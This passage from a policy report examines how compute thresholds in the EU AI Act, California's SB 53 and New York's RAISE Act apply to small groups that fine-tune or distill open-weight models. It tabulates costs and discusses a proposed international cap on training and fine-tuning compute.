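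The model from the beginning of this report was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $6.4 million of H100 time. The table compares this threshold with the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States.

| Compute for the modification (FLOP) | H100 cost | Share of original | Combined compute (FLOP) | Above one third? | Above 15%? |
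|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 × 10²¹ | $10,000 | 0.05% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 4.7 × 10²³ | $1 million | 5% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | $4.3 million | 22% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | $8.6 million | 44% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The rules leave a gap in the $4.3 million case. The combined compute exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk, but the original developer stayed below that threshold and the modifier stayed below the one-third threshold. In the last row, the modifier becomes a provider, and the combined compute would probably also trigger the presumption of systemic risk, because the Act counts cumulative training compute.

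The legal threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model, so a small group is furthest from reaching it when starting from the most powerful model. If a company published weights trained with as much compute as Grok 4, a modifier could spend about $350 million before reaching a third of that compute.

Distillation adds very little to the compute counted under these rules. The Act's explanatory text includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total, so the compute a group uses to run the teacher should count. For the R1 student, generating the text and training on it took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the base model's compute. The 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to build the teacher doesn't count towards the student. Even if it did, the total for the teacher, the base model and the distillation would be about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below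 the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. But the law covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. At $3 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $214 million, so a small group that adapts a frontier model isn't a frontier developer. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

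New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a student distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the 2025 wording may not be what applies in January. Even if the clause survived, it would not affect most small groups. The R1 student cost about $2,300 in compute, and a group able to spend more than $5 million on one student is at or beyond the upper end of what "small" means here.

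Congress may also change how much the state laws matter. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own provisions.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using compute alone to decide how dangerous a model is. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against chips and electricity. Testing a model's abilities gives better information but can't be done until the model exists.

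The filter also keeps the number of cases manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos count fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, when Hugging Face listed more than a million models. A regulator can examine the first group in detail but not the second. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if its compute is below the threshold.

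This defence is persuasive for rules about the largest developers, but much weaker for rules meant to control what small groups can do, because no practical threshold separates a harmful fine-tuned model from thousands of harmless ones. It is better to act earlier, when the original developer decides whether to publish the weights, because that developer has the money to test what people could do with the model after fine-tuning it.

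Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed far stricter limits as part of an international agreement to prevent superintelligent AI. They would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning at 10²³. At $3 per GPU-hour, runs of those sizes would cost about $2.1 million and $210,000, so the caps would restrict well-funded small groups as well as OpenAI. Enforcement would depend partly on how well developers could hide a large run by spreading it across many sites.

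The fine-tuning cap would forbid reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero, which took about seven times the compute limit. It would still allow small-scale distillation, since training the R1 student took less than a hundredth of the limit. Weights that are already public would also remain available. The main effect on small groups would be that no stronger base models or teachers appeared.

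A group with $2.1 million could then train a new model as large as any company in the world could. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would match the compute of Grok 4 in under six years. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better training methods.
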